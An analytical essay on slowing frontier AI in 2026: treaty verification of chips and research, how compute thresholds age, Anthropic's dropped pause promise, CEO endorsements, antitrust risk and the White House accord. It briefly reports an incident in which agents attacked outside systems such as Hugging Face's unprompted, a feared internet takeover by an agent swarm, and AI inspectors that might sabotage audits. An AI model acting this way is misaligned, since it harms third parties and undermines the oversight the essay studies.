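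A more ambitious method is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the job the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Repeating sample jobs is hard because it requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak their secrets.

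### Checking what researchers are doing

Research is harder to check than hardware because much of it needs little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The treaty would leave clusters equivalent to as many as 16 H100s unregistered, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world.

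But inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them on bigger clusters, which are easier to find. Few people have the skills for this research. The treaty's drafters estimate that the leading companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them regularly and track where they work.

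Scher lists 28 methods of enforcing a research ban, including some that prevent violations rather than detect them. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests running sting operations and using lie detector results as a reason to investigate further, though scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable.

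Known AI companies are easier to watch. An AI system could read all their code and report only violations, so that human inspectors never saw trade secrets. Full-time auditors could work in the companies' offices, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power station since 1978. Inspectors could also examine each large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might discover a new method on a few hidden chips, but it would risk exposure if it used the method on a registered cluster. It could still use the method on a hidden cluster, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

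The problem would get worse if AI systems could do the research themselves. A secret project now needs skilled people, any of whom might report it. With a capable enough model, it would need only chips, and inspectors would have few people to interview. However, Scher notes that watching AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching researchers.

Somebody would also have to decide what counts as banned research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to settle this for companies that limit the computing power they use to make AI more capable. They count doubtful cases as capabilities work and mostly ignore work that needs little computing power. Ignoring small experiments makes sense when the limit is on computing power, but a treaty would have to cover them because so many useful discoveries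 start that way. Some researchers would also make forbidden discoveries by accident, and the draft would require each government to set up a secure way to report them.

### How a threshold ages

A fixed threshold allows better models every year as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. For models made by the same method, they assumed that

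C = k log F + b,

where C is capability, F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra operations help, and b measures the quality of the method. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The number of operations needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This is a rough figure, because k differed between the families and the estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. The treaty's drafters relied on an older estimate of a threefold improvement.

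If the sixfold rate continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26/36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. After about two years and seven months, it will take fewer than the treaty's limit of 10^24. The imagined cluster of 1,000 chips, which needed more than three years to train the model, could train an equally capable one in about a month by the end of the second year, so a week's delay before an inspection would matter much more.

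The best models may already need fewer operations than outsiders thought. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have taken more than that. At the sixfold rate, a model comes under the limit a year sooner for each factor of six it is below 10^26.

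The drafters based their limit on the algorithms of mid-2025 and set it just below the 3 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek-V3 took. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a developer could match that model by December 2026 with about 3 × 10^23 operations. If they became three times more efficient, it would take about 7 × 10^23. The treaty would allow either run with the inspectors' approval. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, which is far behind today's best models, but better algorithms would eventually bring a dangerous model under the limit too.

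The limit on unregistered chips becomes outdated in the same way. After two years of sixfold annual gains, less than half an H100 could do what takes 16 today. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the drafters doubt is possible and are sure is undesirable.

The director-general could lower the thresholds in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the Council agreed. The drafters like the consensus rule because it prevents governments from hastily loosening the limits. But it also lets either the United States or China block tighter limits, and the treaty needs regular tightening just to stay as strict as it was.

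Kaplan was discussing another kind of limit, based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This limit would not weaken as methods improved, because loss measures the model instead of the work that went into it. However, it would not cover what the model learned in the second stage, when developers teach it to write code and solve scientific problems.

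The draft treaty's main remedy for ageing is its ban on research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut frontier research effort to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress falls in proportion to effort, a tenth of the effort would reduce a sixfold yearly gain to 6^0.1, or about 1.2-fold. The table shows how many years it would take for a model that needs 10^26 operations today to need only 10^24.

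| Yearly gain before the ban | No research ban | Ban halves progress | Ban cuts progress by 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 | 8.4 | 42 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 5.1 | 26 |
| Fiftyfold | 1.2 | 2.4 | 12 |

If thresholds stayed at their present level, limits on chips would gain only a few years, and a research ban would have to work very well to gain decades. Progress might not fall in proportion to effort, though, because a secret government laboratory could employ the best of the remaining researchers, and a single discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the operations needed about sevenfold. But researchers without large clusters would struggle to test which of their ideas work at scale, so progress might slow even more than the table suggests.

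The greatest uncertainty is whether AI systems will be able to do AI research. If they can, prosecuting human researchers will have much less effect, and a secret project could run many copies of one model on hidden chips. The drafters wanted governments to act before anyone trained such a system, because governments would otherwise have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. In 2026 the leading companies were working to automate their own research, so a treaty signed several years from now would probably be harder to enforce than the one MIRI drafted.

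### Who would hold the power

Enforcing the ban would give governments a great deal of power. They would have a register of every sizeable cluster of AI chips and a list of the people who know how to improve AI, and they could imprison researchers for publishing prohibited results. Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The treaty would also concentrate power internationally. Other members could recommend amendments, but the United States and China could ignore them, and countries that stayed out would lose access to the chips.

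The drafters reply that the alternative is worse. They expect that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. That danger is serious, but it arises only if alignment succeeds. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about present methods, nobody would control the superintelligence, and the case for the treaty would rest on survival rather than the distribution of power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither outcome soon. If they are right, the world would accept the treaty's surveillance and give up useful technology for little benefit.

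The drafters also point out that the American government already inspects nuclear sites, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents make the treaty less strange, but the publication restrictions are legally shaky. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what it described as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether it may automatically classify information that private citizens work out for themselves. A ban on publishing AI research could raise the same question and would affect many more people.

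Governments could limit the abuse of these powers by defining them narrowly, publishing how they use them and sharing oversight with other countries. Protecting whistleblowers would also deter officials from breaking the rules, since their own staff could report them. But the draft lets the two governments with the most power under the treaty decide when the danger has passed, rather than an independent body. Because amending the treaty requires their consensus, either could keep the restrictions in force after the other thought them unnecessary.

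Better ways of checking compliance would reduce some of these burdens. If governments could verify what a chip was doing without learning anything else, there would be less need for foreign inspectors in private data centres. An effective research ban would also spare governments from watching ever smaller computers, though they would have to watch researchers more closely to make the ban work.

### What engineers would have to invent

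Most of the technology for checking chips remotely does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of development. The drafters cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist tampering by a government that would face serious consequences if caught. A year after that estimate, the drafters knew of no significant progress. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to work inside the data centres, or governments would have to switch off existing chips.

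A treaty could start with foreign inspectors and cameras if governments were frightened enough to let them in. A less intrusive treaty would need secure processors, data centres that both sides trust, and software that can recognise forbidden research without exposing trade secrets. Engineers would have to start developing these before governments agreed to use them. Mistakes in this work are probably easier to correct than mistakes in aligning a superhuman agent, because inspectors can replace a faulty safeguard if they discover the fault before anyone has trained a dangerous system.

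Automated code review is partly an alignment problem, however. Scher notes that inspectors would have to be sure that the AI reading a company's code was competent, could not be tricked, and was not trying to sabotage the inspection. Otherwise, they would have to hire enough human experts to read the code, many of them from the same few thousand people whose research the treaty would ban.

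## One company's promise to pause and its withdrawal

A company can hold back without waiting for a treaty. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, and in November it took some smaller steps on its own.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI safety levels based on the precaution levels of biological laboratories. Level 1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the language models of the day, including Anthropic's Claude 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without help. Anthropic had not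 defined level 4 but promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

Level 3 required two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights before it trained such a model. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff, experts had to have tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. The promise therefore covered the decision to build a model as well as the decision to release it.

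Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more capable models faster than it could meet these requirements. Scaling included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so algorithmic progress would not have weakened this limit over time, as it does a compute threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

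Under the policy, Anthropic would decide when to stop by testing a model each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could grow at most fourfold in effective compute before the next one, so it would set off the warning while still at least a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level. Training would then stop until the safeguards were ready. If a model passed the dangerous level anyway, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

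Anthropic also addressed competition. It wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency in which someone like a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor would not have qualified. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

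Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce any of this. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, as long as Anthropic published the change before acting on it.

### What the company removed

The early changes were small. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each new level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it put level 3 safeguards into effect, it decided that its security did not have to stop sophisticated theft by employees. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from large numbers of users.

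Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company wrote that it had promised to make its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It then divided its safeguards into plans it expected to carry out by itself and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

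Anthropic blamed its withdrawal on a "collective action problem", another name for a coordination problem. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

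In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not prove them dangerous. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company might also be unable to implement the next safeguards. RAND had described the highest standard of security, meant to stop the best-equipped intelligence agencies, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made level 4 easy to meet, but it thought that would go against the purpose of the policy.

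The difficulty of the safeguards is a weak reason for Anthropic to drop its promise, because it knew they might be difficult when it made the promise. When it announced the policy in 2023, Anthropic wrote that level 4 might depend on "unsolved research problems" and that the company would have to pause if it fell behind. The stronger reason is that governments and competitors had not done what Anthropic hoped, and in a stag hunt restraint makes sense only if others share it. But Anthropic itself judged what the others were doing, and it stood to gain commercially from its conclusion.

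The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word. Some called AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and many now expected Anthropic to do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

The company still makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means those that cross its threshold for speeding up AI research.

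| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor close behind has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

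In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. But under the last row, it can still go ahead in the situation where competition is most dangerous. One careless company can release all the others from their promises, just as one sceptical government was enough to start a race between two countries.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. For the second, automation would also have to be a plausible cause of much of the increase,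 and the trend would have to look likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold improvement in a normal year, for a combined factor of nine. At double the rate, the combined factor would be 81.

The best outside evidence on whether this has happened is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the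 next year.

The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the tests had understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. Outsiders cannot resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

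If progress doubled, AI would be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. If computing power still grows only threefold in a year, an 81-fold improvement requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and allows for a two- to threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. She assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments are equally important, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. Multiplying progress by two or three would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. She guesses that the true figure is now about ten, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Anthropic's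 staff informally put it at about 12.

If Cotra is roughly right, a company that stopped using AI in its research would lose most of its effective workforce. Limiting such use would therefore be a powerful way to slow a company down, but a company that adopted the limit alone would be at a large disadvantage to competitors that kept using AI.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly that autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than by what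 it had observed from current ones.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that the company's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. A threshold is a poor trigger for a pause if experts with inside access cannot tell to within a few months when it was crossed and competitors are only a few months apart.

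Anthropic's policy did not require a pause when the threshold was met. It called for ambitious research on security, tests of the models' alignment, and a system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. The company also had to publish its findings and let at least one outside expert review them.

The rules had been stricter a year earlier. From October 2024 the policy included a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, and it forbade Anthropic to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company removed that prohibition less than nine months before it announced that it had met the new threshold. Anthropic might have had adequate safeguards ready by then, in which case the old policy would not have required a pause either, but the company would have had to show that it had them.

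### Two weeks and six weeks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record on 30 November and announced several new steps, which Parekh (2026) lists in *AI*. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work during that time. The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. It plans to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve its alignment work and protect its weights from theft. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved. It will not make new frontier models generally available until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

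During the 14-day wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given them. The delay to pretraining is closer to the 2023 promise because it postpones building a model.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world. Even if progress stopped completely during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposals to slowing down to 50. He now thought 85 would have been a more accurate figure than 50, and that the driver should stop.

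Amodei also proposed a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, but as a law that would apply to every leading developer. Häggström objects to making restraint depend on competitors. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against it that autumn, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had replied.

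Other critics think even a short delay is unwise. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei when he first called for a slowdown in September. A common argument against delay is that it helps China, and Amodei accepts part of this argument. He puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so six weeks would be 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. But Anthropic's delay would shrink the lead by that much only if no other American company were close behind, and Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

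### Whether restraint draws others along

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) believes that a careful company has an alternative to stopping or being overtaken. It can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices because they compete for the same employees and customers. When a recruit tells him that a particular practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

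Some evidence besides Amodei's word supports this. Within months of the 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. However, publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, and Anthropic says even its level 3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost. The episode shows that companies will copy precautions that require modest sacrifices, which is weak evidence that they would copy one that made them lose their position in the market.

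If competitors adopted safety policies partly because Anthropic had one, they have less reason to keep the strictest parts now that Anthropic has dropped those parts from its own. Mowshowitz raises the same problem when he asks why anyone else should make the commitment.

Amodei admits to a tension in his argument. A company has more influence over others when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This promise of unilateral restraint depends on the judgement of people whose company is based on the belief that powerful AI can be built safely.

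### What a lead can buy

If a company delays and its nearest competitor does not slow down, the first dangerous system arrives later by the length of the delay or the company's lead, whichever is shorter. With a three-month lead, a six-week delay postpones that system by six weeks, but a one-year delay postpones it by only three months. If the company has no lead, waiting does not postpone the first dangerous system at all, although the company's own system may be safer when it arrives.

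By this reckoning, Häggström's 84 days are an upper limit, and Anthropic would need a lead of nearly three months to gain that much time. The permanent stop he prefers would also gain no more time than the lead, unless it changed what other people did. It might, since governments would find it hard to ignore a leading company that gave up its business out of fear. It could also ease the pressure on the new leader, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a leader takes fewer precautions when it knows that a rival is close. Häggström and Amodei both rely on influence, but Häggström expects a company to have more of it if it stops, while Amodei expects it to have more if it stays ahead, and nobody has yet tested the effect of stopping.

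A delay that gains only a few weeks can still be useful if the company uses them well. Anthropic could use its six weeks to develop alignment methods or security measures that others then adopt, and these would outlast its lead. But each delay shortens the lead, so a company three months ahead could delay twice for six weeks before its competitors caught up. After that, its own policy would no longer require it to wait.

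Money also limits restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October share filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its competitors unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, and that it would not slow down alone. The steps of 30 November went somewhat further than he expected, and investors did not seem to mind. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. A long pause would be harder to afford. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand in October but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It could keep selling its existing models during a pause, as it planned to in 2023, but it would have to meet those commitments while customers could leave for better models from companies that had not paused.

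## Rival companies agreeing to slow down in 2026

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its competitors had not made the same promise. Later in 2026, the heads of several rival companies said publicly that they too wanted AI development to slow down. If they meant it, the obstacle Anthropic had described should have become much easier to overcome.

### The July statement

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They thought society might need more time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure"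 not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow all of them together.

The signatories asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop those tools, both technical and political, for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down, and they did not specify how dangerous the situation would have to become before anyone used the tools. This made the statement easy to sign, since even someone who doubted a slowdown would ever be necessary might want the option.

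Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no one was willing to leave unilaterally. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, warned that the measures would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a good reason for signing something so mild. He thought it helped to establish common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Common knowledge that everyone fears the race makes it safer to hold back in a stag hunt, but changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

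### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei went beyond asking for tools and published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026), in January Amodei had considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on without the democracies. Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet.

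His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outsiders continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
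3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, inviting evaluators in. Amodei compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank, and called it the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. The slowdown itself would come only with the second step, and Amodei wrote that some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

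He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Rivals might accept such a slowdown more readily than a halt, but it is harder to define. It is easy to see that a company has stopped training models, but hard to tell whether it is training them more slowly than it could.

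### The endorsements

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival companies responded to Amodei's essay within nine hours. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI and had not joined earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details "need working through". Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

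Amodei and Musk had already put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. Altman and Hassabis had been vaguer about the risk, so their support was more informative. It suggested that the leaders of four competing companies might see the race as a stag hunt. But a public endorsement is easy to make, and none of the four said how much he was willing to slow down.

David Sacks, a former Trump official who continued to advise the president on AI, argued that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. He later dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, before any government action. If they refused, he wrote, their appeal would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape regulation to its own advantage.

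Judging one company's sincerity by whether it slows down is unfair, because in a stag hunt a company can honestly want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. The test is fairer for four companies that have all just declared the same preference, since they could have proposed a common limit that week, although their lawyers would have had reason to object.

### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to do. A company can generally decide on its own to improve its products more slowly, but if rivals agree to do so, their customers can argue that the companies conspired to deprive them of better products. On 18 September, six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers regarded the executives' public support for a slowdown as an illegal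 agreement.

Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal standards but did not need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety. Both could be right, because OpenAI can improve its own safeguards without permission but might need a waiver to agree with Google on a rate of progress.

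An article in Lawfare, written before the suit, argued that a coordinated pause raises this legal problem most sharply. It quoted a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". In a stag hunt, a conditional promise like this helps because each company can make it without risking being the only one to stop. But several companies that exchange such promises begin to look like parties to an agreement. The author thought uncertainty about the law, real or perceived, was already discouraging companies from working together on safety.

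In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would show companies what the government was likely to challenge, but it might not protect them from private lawsuits, and private customers sued in September. A law requiring every developer to slow down would offer more protection, since companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. The legal risk therefore makes companies more dependent on the government, even though Sacks told them not to wait for it.

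### The White House accord

The government offered the companies something milder, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" was the term Trump had adopted for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

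The accord asks companies to set up four layers of control:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| An internal checking team | Makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work |
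| An independent committee of the board | Receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems |

If a model in training breaks into another company's network, the internal controls should detect it. If they fail, the checking team or the outside auditor should find out why, and the board committee should make sure the company fixes them. The accord does not require the company to stop training in the meantime. It sets no maximum for computing power, no minimum time between models and no level of ability at which development must pause, so a company could comply fully and still double its rate of progress.

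The accord could slow development indirectly, since a board that received an alarming audit might delay a model, but boards could already do that. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices.

The list of signatories also suggests that the accord committed companies to little restraint. Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed, though he had disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Including companies that had not called for a slowdown broadened the agreement, but the signatories agreed only on supervision, not on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

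Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord doesn't rule out later laws, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could eventually use those meetings to agree on a limit to the pace of AI development, but they would then face the antitrust problem again.

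### The models that followed

The companies continued to release more capable models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the research group Epoch AI gave it a record 174 points on an index that combines many tests. That was five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at the usual rate of about 14 points a year. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks.

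In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities useful for AI research and found that the models were still improving rapidly in November.

These releases are weaker evidence of broken promises than they seem. Developers had probably begun training many of the models before 12 September, and a company that stopped all training that day could have kept releasing finished models for weeks. Amodei had also said that progress would "still seem fast". The releases do show that the declarations did not persuade the companies to withhold models they had already built. The clearest delay in development was Anthropic's unilateral postponement of its next pretraining run, announced at the end of November.

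Investors gave the companies a reason to keep going, because anyone who buys in at such high valuations is betting on rapid growth. On the day of the accord, Basu reports, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

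But investors also have reasons to care about safety. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic was under pressure to assure investors that safety problems would not disrupt its share sale, and that it spent much of its presentation on its precautions. An investor might accept a delay that applied to every company, since none would lose customers to a faster rival. Much of the pressure from investors may therefore come from competition. If so, a binding limit on every company would relieve it, though less so for investors who were counting on the whole industry to grow quickly.

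### Outside evaluators

The companies made more progress with the evaluators. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an outsider cannot learn about these procedures by questioning the model.

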